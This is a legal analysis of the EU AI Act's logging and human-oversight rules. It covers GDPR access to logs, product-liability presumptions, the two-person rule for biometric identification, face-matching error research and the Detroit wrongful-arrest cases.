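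The Act doesn't give applicant 173 a right to see the log. She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority doesn't have to show her what it finds. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The employer might reply that the software ranked the candidates and a recruiter approved the result. Without the log, she couldn't check whether that was true.

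The GDPR offers her more, because it entitles people to the personal data that an organisation holds about them. The CJEU's *Case C-579/21* (2023) tested how far this right extends to logs. In 2014, an employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who was also a customer, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, exactly when and why. The bank said it had been investigating a possible conflict of interest, but refused to name the employees because their identities were their own personal data. Finland's data protection authority agreed with the bank.

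The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to know when and why their data were consulted, according to its press release, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023). The bank in the case did not necessarily have to disclose who had consulted the data. A summary on Mondaq explains that the GDPR entitles people to ask about the "recipients" of their data, but that employees acting under the bank's authority and instructions are not recipients. The court made an exception where a person needs the names to exercise their GDPR rights effectively, as long as the employees' rights are also considered. Advice on this varies, and Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files* tells organisations that a copy of a search log should generally identify the employee who searched, with certain exceptions.

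In the Finnish case, the bank told the customer that every employee who had processed his data had given its internal auditors a statement explaining why. An automatic log would rarely contain those reasons.

Applicant 173 could use the ruling to ask when anyone at the company had consulted her application, and why. The recruitment software logged no one consulting it, so a truthful answer based on its log would list only automatic processing. The employer would have to report separately when and why anyone had read the e-mailed copy. These answers would help her more than an Article 86 explanation, provided she asks while the data still exist.

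### A lawsuit after nine months

In the original example, the employer still had its log when the applicant complained after two months. The outcome changes if she waits longer. The dates below assume that the provider first sold the software in January 2028, so that the Act applies to it.

| Date | Event | Evidence of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2028 | The recruiter approves shortlist 58 and the software rejects applicant 173 | The full log, plus any notes and e-mails |
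| 6 September 2028 | The employer deletes the log | Any notes and e-mails it has chosen to keep |
| October 2028 | A former employee tells the applicant that nobody read the applications | The same, plus the former employee's account |
| 6 December 2028 | The applicant sues the employer | Surviving notes, witnesses and the provider's technical documentation |

The deletion was lawful if six months was an appropriate period and no other law required a longer one. The applicant could argue that six months was too short because national law gave her more time to sue. Even if the court agreed, it would have to apply national rules of evidence to decide what to infer from the missing entries, because the AI Act has no rule on this.

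Deleting the log hurts the applicant more than the employer. The log could not have proved that the recruiter reviewed the applications carefully, but it would have shown that she never opened application 173 in the software. An employer whose log showed approvals after six seconds would benefit even more from deleting it. Employers have a reason to keep their logs longer than the law requires if they are careful, and to delete them on the first permitted day if they are careless.

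She could have prevented part of the loss. Under Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR, a person who needs their data for a legal claim can require an organisation that no longer needs the data to restrict its use of them instead of deleting them. A request in August would have preserved her CV, her score and probably the approval that led to her rejection. It might not have preserved the record of which other candidates' pages the recruiter had opened.

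She had to use this remedy before October, but she had no grounds for suspicion until then. Article 26(11) would at least have required the employer to tell her that it was using a high-risk system. If the provider hosted the software, it might also have kept its own copy of the logs for longer, but the AI Act gives her no right to demand it. A court might be able to order the provider to produce that copy, depending on national procedure.

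### Missing logs under the new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products make some evidence easier to obtain. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. It makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states have to write it into national law, but not all are ready. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

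The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will not help applicant 173. It compensates for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. Losing a job opportunity or a loan is usually one or the other.

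Suppose an AI system marks a scan as clear, a radiologist confirms the result, and the patient later suffers harm because both missed a tumour. She sues the manufacturer. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 of the revised Product Liability Directive requires the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, this can include documents that the manufacturer must create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. The manufacturer might therefore have to extract the entries for her scan from a much larger log.

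If the manufacturer fails to disclose such evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A missing log may have the same effect, depending on why it is missing.

- If the manufacturer has the log and refuses to produce it, the presumption applies.
- If the manufacturer lawfully deleted the log before the claim, the log is no longer at its disposal. On the wording of Article 9 there is then nothing to disclose, so the presumption probably does not apply. The directive leaves sanctions for breaching the disclosure duty to national law, and courts may treat deliberate destruction differently.
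- If the product never had the logging functions that the law requires, another presumption can apply. Article 10 covers breaches of mandatory safety requirements that protect against the risk of the damage suffered, and the recitals expressly mention a product without the required means to log its operation. Article 12 of the AI Act will become such a requirement for many medical systems only in August 2028, and the Commission may limit it for some products.
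- If only the hospital held the log, the disclosure duty does not help the patient, since the hospital is not the defendant. A hospital is liable under the directive only if it falls into one of its categories, for example because it developed the system for its own use. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties.

A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but, despite disclosure, still faces excessive difficulties in proving it. The directive mentions technical complexity in particular as a source of such difficulties. A patient might argue that the missing log adds to her difficulties, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely.

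These presumptions concern the product and, in some circumstances, whether a defect caused the harm, but none of them establishes that the radiologist failed to look at the scan. Whether the radiologist looked matters less to the patient under Article 13, because the manufacturer's liability to her does not fall when somebody else's act or omission contributed to the damage. The radiologist's behaviour could still be relevant to whether the product was defective. The recitals count some foreseeable inattention, such as that of a distracted machine operator, as part of a product's normal use. A patient might argue that an interface was unsafe because it encouraged radiologists to click through scans, and log entries showing how quickly they clicked would support her.

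The retention periods can end before the time to claim does. An injured person can generally sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company, subject to a general ten-year limit. A manufacturer that keeps logs for only six months may avoid disclosing them, but it also loses evidence it could use to rebut a presumption.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed separate rules for claims that depend on fault, such as a claim that a hospital or employer supervised its system carelessly. The proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have introduced common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof (Council of the EU, 2024). The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist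 allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### The overseer's privacy

A log entry that names the recruiter and records when she clicked is also personal data about her. The Finnish authority relied on this when it treated the bank's log data as relating to the employees and not to the customer. Bird & Bird's *CJEU subject access case* explains that the Court of Justice took a wider view, under which log information about who consulted a customer's data can also be the customer's personal data. The applicant and the recruiter may therefore both have rights over the same entry, even though the applicant wants to see it and the recruiter wants it kept private.

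The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An employer has good reason to record which recruiter approved a shortlist, but less obvious reason to record every page she opened and how long she spent on it. Such records can also change how people work. If a manager sees that one recruiter takes thirty-five minutes over a shortlist and another takes five, the slower one may come under pressure to speed up, which would make her reviews worse.

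The datenschutz notizen article argues for recording more, because logs of who reviewed a decision, and when, help to ensure that oversight is more than rubber-stamping. This is optimistic for a single decision, such as the approval of shortlist 58. It is more convincing over hundreds of decisions, where a recruiter who always approves within seconds would stand out. But finding that pattern requires months of data about an identifiable employee, the kind of monitoring that most concerns workers.

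Keeping logs for a shorter time also protects the applicants. The log may contain the CVs of all 400 applicants, most of whom will never dispute the outcome. The longer the employer keeps these CVs, the more people a data breach could harm.

Under Article 26(7), employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but they need not consult them. The duty covers workers "subject to" the system, which may not include a recruiter who operates the software, even if it monitors her closely. Stronger rights have to come from other law. Article 2(11) lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers and allow collective agreements that do the same. For example, an agreement could bar managers from using review times to assess performance and let them see a reviewer's name only when somebody disputes a decision.

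An employer generally cannot protect its recruiters by deleting log entries about them after a month, because the six-month minimum covers everything the system logs automatically. It has more choice over what the system records. The provider could log a code instead of a name and let the employer keep the key linking codes to names separately. This would limit who could identify the recruiter, though the data would still not be anonymous. The provider could also leave out page views and timings, which would spare recruiters the most intrusive monitoring but remove the only automatic evidence of whether they had examined anything.

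## The two-person rule for remote biometric identification

For remote biometric identification, the Act requires two people to check a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. The general logging duty is less strict and lets a recruitment system, for example, leave out the name of the recruiter who approved a shortlist.

A November 2022 draft of the Act, quoted by BSI, already called for specific requirements on both logging and human oversight for remote biometric identification systems. One stated reason was that inaccurate matches could be biased by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

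### What the two people have to do

Article 14(5), as given on the European Commission's page, bars a deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The rule restricts the deployer, but formally it is part of the provider's duty to design oversight measures. A provider can build the check into the software, for example by withholding a matched person's name until two accounts have confirmed the match, or it can instruct the deployer to have two people check.

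The rule also applies to private organisations. The European Commission's examples of remote biometric identification include searching a broadcaster's archive for the faces of public figures, and comparing stadium footage of an incident with a database to identify the offenders. A face-recognition gate that checks for blacklisted spectators at the stadium entrance does not count, because people take an active part by stepping in front of the camera. A football club could therefore need two people to verify a match from its CCTV footage, even though the rule would not require anyone to verify a match at the gate.

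The Act does not define "separately". The word could require only two acts of confirmation, so two colleagues who look at one screen together and each press a button would comply. Or it could require two judgements, each formed without knowledge of the other. The stricter meaning fits the purpose better, since a second person who goes along with the first adds little protection against a false match. However, only experiments on face checking can show how much a second check helps.

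The article also doesn't specify what happens when the two verifiers disagree. It requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so if the second verifier rejects a match, the deployer could keep asking others until one confirms it. A court might well find this contrary to the purpose of the rule, but it would first need to know about the rejection.

### Four minimum log fields

For these systems, Article 12(3), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets a minimum that the logging capabilities must provide:

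- the start and end date and time of each use of the system;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input data;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people involved in verifying the results, as referred to in Article 14(5).

The last field is better evidence of who the overseers were than anything the Act requires of a recruitment log, but it is much less useful for finding out what they did. The required fields don't include the time of each verification or the answer each person gave. The log therefore need not show whether the two people checked the match before or after the deployer acted. Someone who rejects a match has also been "involved in the verification", so two names in the log are compatible with two confirmations, one or none. Nor does the log have to record whether the second person could see the first one's answer.

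The list also omits the matched database entry. A provider has good reason to log it under the general purposes in Article 12(2), because it is part of the system's output. With only the four minimum fields, an investigator would have the camera image and the name of the database. To find out which photograph the two people had compared with that image, the investigator might have to repeat the search, and the database may have changed by then.

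### A record with two names

Suppose spectators throw flares during a football match on 11 March 2028. National law allows the club to run face recognition on its footage. The Act applies because the club's system first went on sale that January. The system matches one face to a man in the club's database of earlier incidents, and the club bans him for two years. He says he was at home that afternoon. The club responds with the following record, which contains everything on the Article 12(3) list.

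| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start of use | 11 March 2028, 18:02:10 |
| End of use | 11 March 2028, 18:31:45 |
| Reference database | Stadium incidents, 2024–2028 |
| Input data that led to a match | Face image, camera 14, 16:47:09 |
| People involved in verification | M. Keller, J. Novak |

Keller ran the search. He may have compared the camera image with the database photograph feature by feature and confirmed the match, and Novak may have done the same in another room without knowing his answer. Or Keller may have confirmed the match and told Novak he had found the man, and she may have clicked "confirm" without looking at either picture. Novak may also have studied both images, concluded that they showed different people and rejected the match, and a manager may have imposed the ban anyway.

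All three histories produce this record. In the first, the club complies with Article 14(5); in the second, the review is nominal; and in the third, the club breaks the rule outright. The record identifies the two people, but it doesn't show what either decided or whether they examined the images. It is therefore weaker than the recruitment log, which at least contained a click on "approve".

More fields in the log would distinguish some of these cases. If it recorded each person's answer, the banned man could find Novak's rejection. If it recorded times, a confirmation by Novak three seconds after Keller's would count against the club, like the loan officer's six-second click. The software could also hide Keller's answer until Novak had entered her own, and log that it had done so. That entry would be good evidence that she had not seen his answer on the screen, though he could still have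 told her what it was.

None of these fields would show whether Novak was free to disagree. Article 14(5) requires each verifier to have the necessary authority, but Keller might be her supervisor and want the case closed that evening.

### Two readings of recital 73

In its defence, the club could quote a sentence from the Act's recitals, which explain its articles. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two-person requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and "it could be sufficient" that the system's logs automatically record the separate verifications. The two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system, so Keller was allowed to verify the result of his own search.

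In the club's view, this settles the matter. The legislators considered how a deployer should document the two checks and chose the least burdensome method available. Article 12(3) specifies what the log must contain about the verifiers, and the club's log contains it. If the authorities also demanded signed statements or written reasons, they would impose the burden that the recital warns against. This is a strong argument about paperwork. An authority that fined the club only for having no written report from Novak would struggle to reconcile the fine with the recital.

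The banned man can read the same sentence differently, because the word "could" leaves room for cases in which a log is not sufficient. The sentence also applies only if two separate verifications took place, and clicking without looking at the pictures is not a verification. Recitals help courts to interpret an EU law, but they cannot override its articles, and Article 14(5) makes the deployer's action depend on the verification itself.

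He also argues from what the log contains. The recital describes a log of "the separate verifications", whereas the minimum in Article 12(3) is a list of the people involved. A log with one entry per person, each with a time and an answer, would match the recital's description, but the club's record, which lists two names under a single search, does not. A provider that builds only the statutory minimum may therefore leave its customers without the kind of log the recital lets them rely on.

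The most convincing interpretation lies between the two. A log can replace a separate report if it records two distinct verifications, but other evidence can still rebut it. If the door system shows that Novak left the building at 17:50, two perfect log entries will not prove that the club complied. The second entry is especially important because the recital allows the system's operator to be one of the two verifiers. Keller chose which image to search with and saw the system's suggestion before he verified anything, so only Novak could have looked at the match afresh.

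### The biometric clause in the draft logging standard

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, could require the missing details. Its clause 5.6 sets extra requirements for remote biometric identification, with subclauses that follow the four fields of Article 12(3). CEN-CENELEC's published table of contents lists subclause 5.6.5 as "Natural persons involved in review". DIN's contents list for the German edition numbers it 5.6.4 because that list has no separate heading for the reference database.

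The requirements under this heading are in the paid text. They must be short, since the subclause starts on page 18 and the next clause starts on page 19. They could still require a time and an answer for each reviewer, and a provider that buys the draft should check for both.

The draft's definitions, which are free to read, define traceability in the context of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. An authority or provider should be able to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that aim without containing anything about the quality of Novak's review.

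The draft also defines "operational use" as a continuous period during which the system is active and performing identification. A system that compares every face in a crowd with a watchlist might run for three hours and produce forty matches in a single use. If the log listed reviewers only once per use, it could contain eight names and forty matches without showing who checked each match. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify each identification on which the deployer acts, so the log needs to link reviewers' names to individual matches.

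Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require providers to ensure that logs are kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. This would help people who discover an error late. A person convicted after a false match, for example, might need the verifiers' names years later, after the Act's six-month minimum retention period has expired.

### The exception for police, border and asylum authorities

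The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Without such a law, two police officers must verify the match. It is unclear whether the law has to mention the requirement expressly, or whether a police statute that lets one officer decide is enough. An express provision is safer, because EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly.

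Private companies can sometimes use the exception too, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes activities carried out on behalf of the police (the definition appears in an annotated version of *Recital 73*). A contractor that searches footage for a police force could use it, but a football club enforcing its own bans could not.

The case for an exception is strongest when police have only minutes to act. According to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*, Sweden's parliament has approved a law that lets police use live face recognition in cases such as kidnapping. If a camera at a railway station identifies a kidnapper, he may leave before a second officer has checked the match. This argument does not apply to searches of footage recorded weeks earlier.

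Few Member States, if any, appear to have used the exception. National legislation on police face recognition has focused instead on the authorisation that Article 26(10) requires for certain searches of recorded material. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026), a draft bill from July, surveys other countries' progress on this requirement. Sweden plans to have prosecutors authorise searches, and in the Czech Republic the courts authorise them. Austria, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania and Spain will decide later.

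According to the explanatory notes to Finland's bill, the candidates that the system finds are only indicative, and an official always makes the final decision. This is close to a one-person check, but it only describes police practice. None of the bill's ten sections, as the notes explain them, declares a second verifier disproportionate, so the two-person rule will bind the Finnish police unless another Finnish law does. An exemption for the searches that the bill covers would also be hard to justify, because the police expect to need only about ten permits a year.

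The Swedish Government's ministry memorandum *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) explains that even searches that need no authorisation must comply with the Act's other rules on high-risk systems. Those rules include Article 14(5), unless Swedish law sets it aside.

Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte* reports that civil society groups in Germany have objected that draft laws on biometric internet searches by the police do not provide for human review of the automated analyses. If they are right, the omission would not by itself remove the two-person rule, because an EU regulation applies without being copied into national law.

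The Finnish bill mentions another way to avoid the two-person rule, which could matter more than the exception. It notes that a system for identifying people in recorded material is not high-risk if it is used only for preparatory tasks. A police force might argue that a list of candidates only prepares the officer's decision. If that argument succeeded, neither the two-person rule nor the logging duty would apply. The argument is doubtful because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, and the Act always counts systems that profile people as high-risk.

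### Whether police logs must still name someone

Article 12(3) has no exception of its own, so it is not obvious what happens to the name field in a country that exempts its police from the two-person rule. It is fairly clear that the provider's software must still be able to record the verifiers, because the list of minimum fields applies to every remote biometric identification system, whoever buys it.

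It is less certain what the police must enter there. The field concerns verification "as referred to in Article 14(5)". If national law has lifted the two-person requirement, one can argue that no such verification takes place and there is nobody to name. One can also argue that the exception removes only the need for two separate verifiers, so a single officer who checks a match is still involved in verifying the result and the log should identify her.

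The second interpretation serves the purpose of logging better and would add almost no burden for the police, but the first has a solid basis in the text because of the cross-reference. Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for law enforcement, also requires police forces to log who consulted personal data, but a person can consult a record without verifying a match.

### Authorisations, police files and annual reports

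Article 26(10), as given on the European Commission's page, adds rules, mainly for the police, on identifying people in recorded material. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority subject to judicial review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence.

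In the Swedish Government's examples, the national forensic centre makes an initial identification when it compares an unknown offender's face with photographs in a register. Investigators need authorisation when they already have a suspect and search camera footage to trace his movements. A false match may do the most damage at the initial stage, where it can draw an innocent person into an investigation. The Act requires no outside approval for these initial searches, but national law may. In Sweden, the forensic centre needs a prosecutor's decision before it makes the comparison. The two-person rule is a particularly important safeguard where national law requires no such approval.

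However national law treats the two-person rule, police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. To show that they complied, they need evidence of a human assessment or of other grounds for the decision. If the log names no verifier, that evidence has to come from elsewhere, most obviously the police file.

Every use of such a system must be documented in the relevant file, which market surveillance and data protection authorities can request. An officer writing the entry can include details that an automatic log usually lacks, such as which facial features she compared, whether her colleague disagreed and how they resolved the disagreement. But Article 26(10) only requires documentation of the use, so an entry with the date, the image and the result would probably suffice. The authorities also cannot obtain sensitive operational data, and a police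 force might argue that this includes its officers' names or methods.

The Finnish Government's draft would add some records. Each permit application must name the official who directs and supervises the use of the system, though that official need not verify any match. The notes suggest that the permit office use a computer system that logs every viewing of an application and every decision. A court could then have a fuller record of who read the application than of who compared the faces. The person searched for could ask the Helsinki District Court to review the permit, but the questions the notes list for the court concern whether the search was legal and necessary, not how carefully officers checked the result.

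If the authority refuses authorisation, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete "the personal data linked to the use". Read literally, this includes the verifiers' names, which the six-month retention rule would otherwise preserve. Deletion protects the person whose face the police searched for, but it could also destroy the evidence of how the police handled the match. It would make more sense to delete the biometric data and keep the verifiers' names and the times, but the Act doesn't provide for this. A draft decree that Italian ministers approved in August 2026 raises a comparable problem. It requires the removal of images and data collected without authorisation, with an exception whose scope is unclear, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*.

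Deployers must also report every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on their use of these systems. The wording is not limited to the police, so it may also cover the football club. A report can combine several deployments and omit sensitive operational data, and the Act does not specify which figures it must contain. The most useful figures would be the number of matches and how many of them the first and second verifiers each rejected. If second verifiers had agreed with the first in all of a thousand cases, an authority would have reason to ask whether they were examining the images. Ten cases a year, the number of permits Finland expects, would be too few to tell. Sweden's memorandum proposes making the data protection authority the market surveillance authority for police identification systems too, so a single body would receive the reports and could request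 the files behind them.

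## Whether a second check catches false face matches

The two-person rule rests on the assumption that Novak will probably notice if Keller accepts a false match. How often she does depends on how easily people make this mistake, whether two people tend to make it about the same faces, and whether she knows Keller's answer before she looks. Psychologists have run experiments on each of these. Court papers from the cases of two people wrongly arrested by police in Detroit after face recognition searches describe the checks that came before the arrests.

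### One person's error rate

People recognise familiar faces well but are poor at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this on the kind of list that such software produces. For each passport applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million Australian passport photographs. In half the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants in the main experiment had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that the list had no match.

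The 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work were right 48.1% of the time. The 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service made no measurable difference.

These figures overstate the risk to an innocent person, because the errors include missing an applicant who was on the list. Tests that present one pair at a time give a cleaner estimate. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers judged deliberately difficult pairs of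 photographs. Those who worked without any hint accepted 19% of the pairs that showed two different people.

An error rate of 20% is therefore a reasonable assumption for one checker. A trained examiner with good photographs should do better, and a hurried employee looking at a blurred CCTV image may do worse. Article 14(5) requires the verifiers to be competent and trained, but a training certificate is weak evidence that someone can match faces well. According to *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a 2026 study, courses lasting hours or days improve face matching by around 6% or not at all. A football club would learn more by testing Keller and Novak on pairs of faces whose identities it already knows.

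### What a second person adds

If Keller accepts 20% of false matches, and Novak judges each one independently with the same error rate, both accept 4%. If Novak instead sees Keller's approval and repeats it nine times in ten, both accept 18%. The table gives these results for 1,000 false matches, along with two less obvious cases.

| How the club checks | Calculation | False matches that pass, out of 1,000 |
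|---|---|---|
| Keller alone | 20% | 200 |
| Both separately, all false matches equally difficult | 20% × 20% = 4% | 40 |
| Both separately, a quarter of the false matches are close lookalikes | (25% × 65% × 65%) + (75% × 5% × 5%) = 10.75% | about 108 |
| Both separately, and a third person decides if they disagree | 4% + (32% × 20%) = 10.4% | 104 |
| Novak sees Keller's approval and repeats it nine times in ten | 20% × 90% = 18% | 180 |

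In the lookalike case, the close lookalikes fool 65% of checkers and the other false matches fool 5%. Each checker still accepts 20% of false matches on average. But most of the matches that fool Keller also fool Novak, so the second check catches far fewer than multiplying the two 20% rates would suggest. Putting the checkers in separate rooms would not help, because the resemblance is in the photographs.

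Face recognition makes this problem likely because the software searches a large database for the most similar faces. White and colleagues concluded that searching an enormous database makes the human's job significantly harder. Howard and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dowsett and Burton in which people matched faces more accurately in pairs than alone. However, the pairs did no better than their more accurate member, or did worse than they would have if the two people's errors had been independent.

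Combining judgements still improves accuracy. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found a gain from combining different people's answers on the same passport task, and *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found a gain even from combining one person's repeated answers. Part of the error must therefore come from momentary lapses. A second person can correct these lapses, but is less likely to correct an error on a face that nearly everybody gets wrong.

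Article 14(5) has no rule for disagreements, so the case with a third person matters. Keller and Novak would disagree about 320 of the 1,000 false matches, and the third person would accept 64 of those. A club that always asked a third person to settle disagreements would lose more than a third of the protection that two independent checkers provide.

The club would have an understandable reason to seek one, because a second check also blocks some correct matches. Without a hint, Howard's volunteers recognised 70% of the pairs that showed the same person. Two independent checkers with that success rate would both confirm only 49%, so the club would miss about half of the offenders the software correctly found.

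The log required by Article 12(3) could be identical in all the two-person cases, except for the third person's name. It would list Keller and Novak whether their procedure let through 40 or 180 false matches in 1,000.

### Knowing the first answer

Howard and colleagues measured how much an earlier answer sways the next person. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of face pairs and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group received no hint. The others saw "same person" or "different people" printed beside each pair. Some of them were told that these labels came from a computer, and the rest were told that they came from a human. The researchers excluded 33 people who got easy pairs of celebrity faces wrong.

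| What the volunteers saw | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label had the same effect whether volunteers were told it came from a human or a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. Novak knows that the software proposed the match and that Keller agreed with it, so she may feel pressure from both.

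The effect in this experiment was far smaller than if the second checker had copied the first nine times in ten. If the first checker accepts 19% of false matches and the second, given the label "same", accepts 25%, both accept about 4.8%. Without the label, both would accept 3.6%. The 18% in the earlier calculation is better treated as a bad case than as an estimate of normal behaviour.

Several features of real workplaces could increase the effect. The labels in the experiment were right only half the time. Keller would presumably be right more often, which gives Novak a better reason to trust him. The volunteers also had as long as they wanted, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people rely more on an algorithm's answer when they have to hurry. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face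 recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks covered part of the face. Hats and scarves in stadium footage might have a similar effect, though the study did not test them.

Telling Novak to ignore Keller's answer may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), the screen showed an answer for each pair of faces, supposedly from an algorithm, that was wrong in 20% of trials. According to the 2025 study on time pressure, participants followed these answers even when told to disregard them. Fysh and Bindemann also found that overruling a wrong answer was harder than reaching the right one unaided. These findings are a good reason to hide Keller's answer from Novak.

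Howard and colleagues found no sign that the labels made people look less carefully. Volunteers with labels could tell matching from non-matching pairs about as well as those without, but they needed less resemblance to accept a match when the label was "same". A log of how long Novak had both pictures on her screen would probably not show this influence, because she could study them for two minutes and still be swayed by Keller's answer.

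*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that face recognition algorithms helped people detect mismatches when these were rare, although they could also bias people. But the paper describes earlier results on people working with such systems as far from ideal.

Research on automation bias outside face recognition also gives reason for caution about relying on pairs. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone while automated aids monitored a system and recommended actions. Crews were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong recommendation that other information contradicted, and to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

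Accepting a false match is an error of the first kind, so the study supports training the verifiers. It also weakens the case for reading "separately" in Article 14(5) loosely enough to let two colleagues check a match together. However, the crews were not comparing faces, and because they worked as a team, the result is weaker evidence about two people who each decide without knowing the other's answer.

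### The arrest of Robert Williams

Detroit's police are not subject to the AI Act, but for several years their policy has resembled its two-person rule. In October 2018, a thief took five watches from a Shinola shop in the city. According to an internal police presentation, *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024), a detective asked for a face recognition search in March 2019. No trained examiner was on duty in Detroit, so the request went to the Michigan State Police, who named Robert Williams as a lead after what is described in the presentation as a "peer-reviewed examination". The presentation came to light through Williams's lawsuit.

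Williams was not the thief. The search had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera with his expired driving licence photograph, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped to represent him. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen only footage of the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. Officers arrested him at home in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours. After watching a video of the interrogation, the detective in charge concluded that police had the wrong man.

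The Detroit Police Department had no formal policy on face recognition when it requested the search. A directive in force from 19 September 2019 introduced one, under which an examiner who found a lead had to corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all of them had to sign. A report also had to "detail how the examiner came to their conclusion", so the directive required evidence of the examination itself, which Article 12(3) does not.

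The police blamed the detective work. The chief at the time, James Craig, apologised for "shoddy investigative work" (ClickOnDetroit, *‘Shoddy investigative work’*, 2020). A lawyer for the city told Cities Today that the technology was not at fault and that the department had upheld misconduct charges against several of its members.

The internal presentation concludes that the later policy would have prevented the arrest. That is probably right, because the policy limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and this was a shop theft. It is much less clear that a second examiner would have prevented it, since the lead from the state police had already been peer reviewed. The presentation doesn't name the reviewer or describe the review.

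### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Detroit's two-examiner policy was more than three years old when police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff. An armed man had robbed a driver of his car in January 2023, and police were looking for a woman who had been with the driver before the robbery. They had an image of her from a petrol station camera.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the search, which produced 73 candidates that an investigator in the police intelligence unit narrowed down to one, Woodruff. The record names the investigator, the crime analyst who then "peer reviewed" the lead, and the manager who confirmed it.

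These were the human checks that the policy called for, and the lead was still false. The image was low quality, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Nobody knows whether she was in the police database. If she was not, all 73 candidates were wrong, and the correct result would have been to reject them all.

The judge found no evidence in the record of how the investigator got from 73 faces to one. The defence argued that FBI training had enabled him to do this and that the analyst had similar training, but the exhibits it cited did not support its claims about the training or the method. An expert for the defence also vouched for the investigator's training without explaining how he knew about it. The department's slides from September 2021 still required the examiner to report how they reached the conclusion, but the court had no such account for this lead.

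On the four questions, the record is good on who the reviewers were and adequate on whether they acted on this match. It has almost nothing on whether the analyst examined the faces or only endorsed her colleague's choice, and nothing on how free she was to reject it. She also seems to have known his answer. Detroit Police Department (2021) describes one examiner finding a lead and a second then corroborating it. Detroit Police Department (2024) describes the same sequence, with a supervisor reviewing the result last. Howard's volunteers accepted more false matches under this arrangement.

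The next day, the robbed driver picked Woodruff's photograph from a set of six. The software had put her forward because she resembled the woman in the footage, so the driver was in effect another checker facing the same close lookalike, and his choice did not independently confirm the match. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argues that this makes a mistaken choice likely, since an officer had chosen the other photographs by hand and they looked less like the suspect. Detroit's police chief, James White, had acknowledged in 2023 that a line-up can be tainted in this way.

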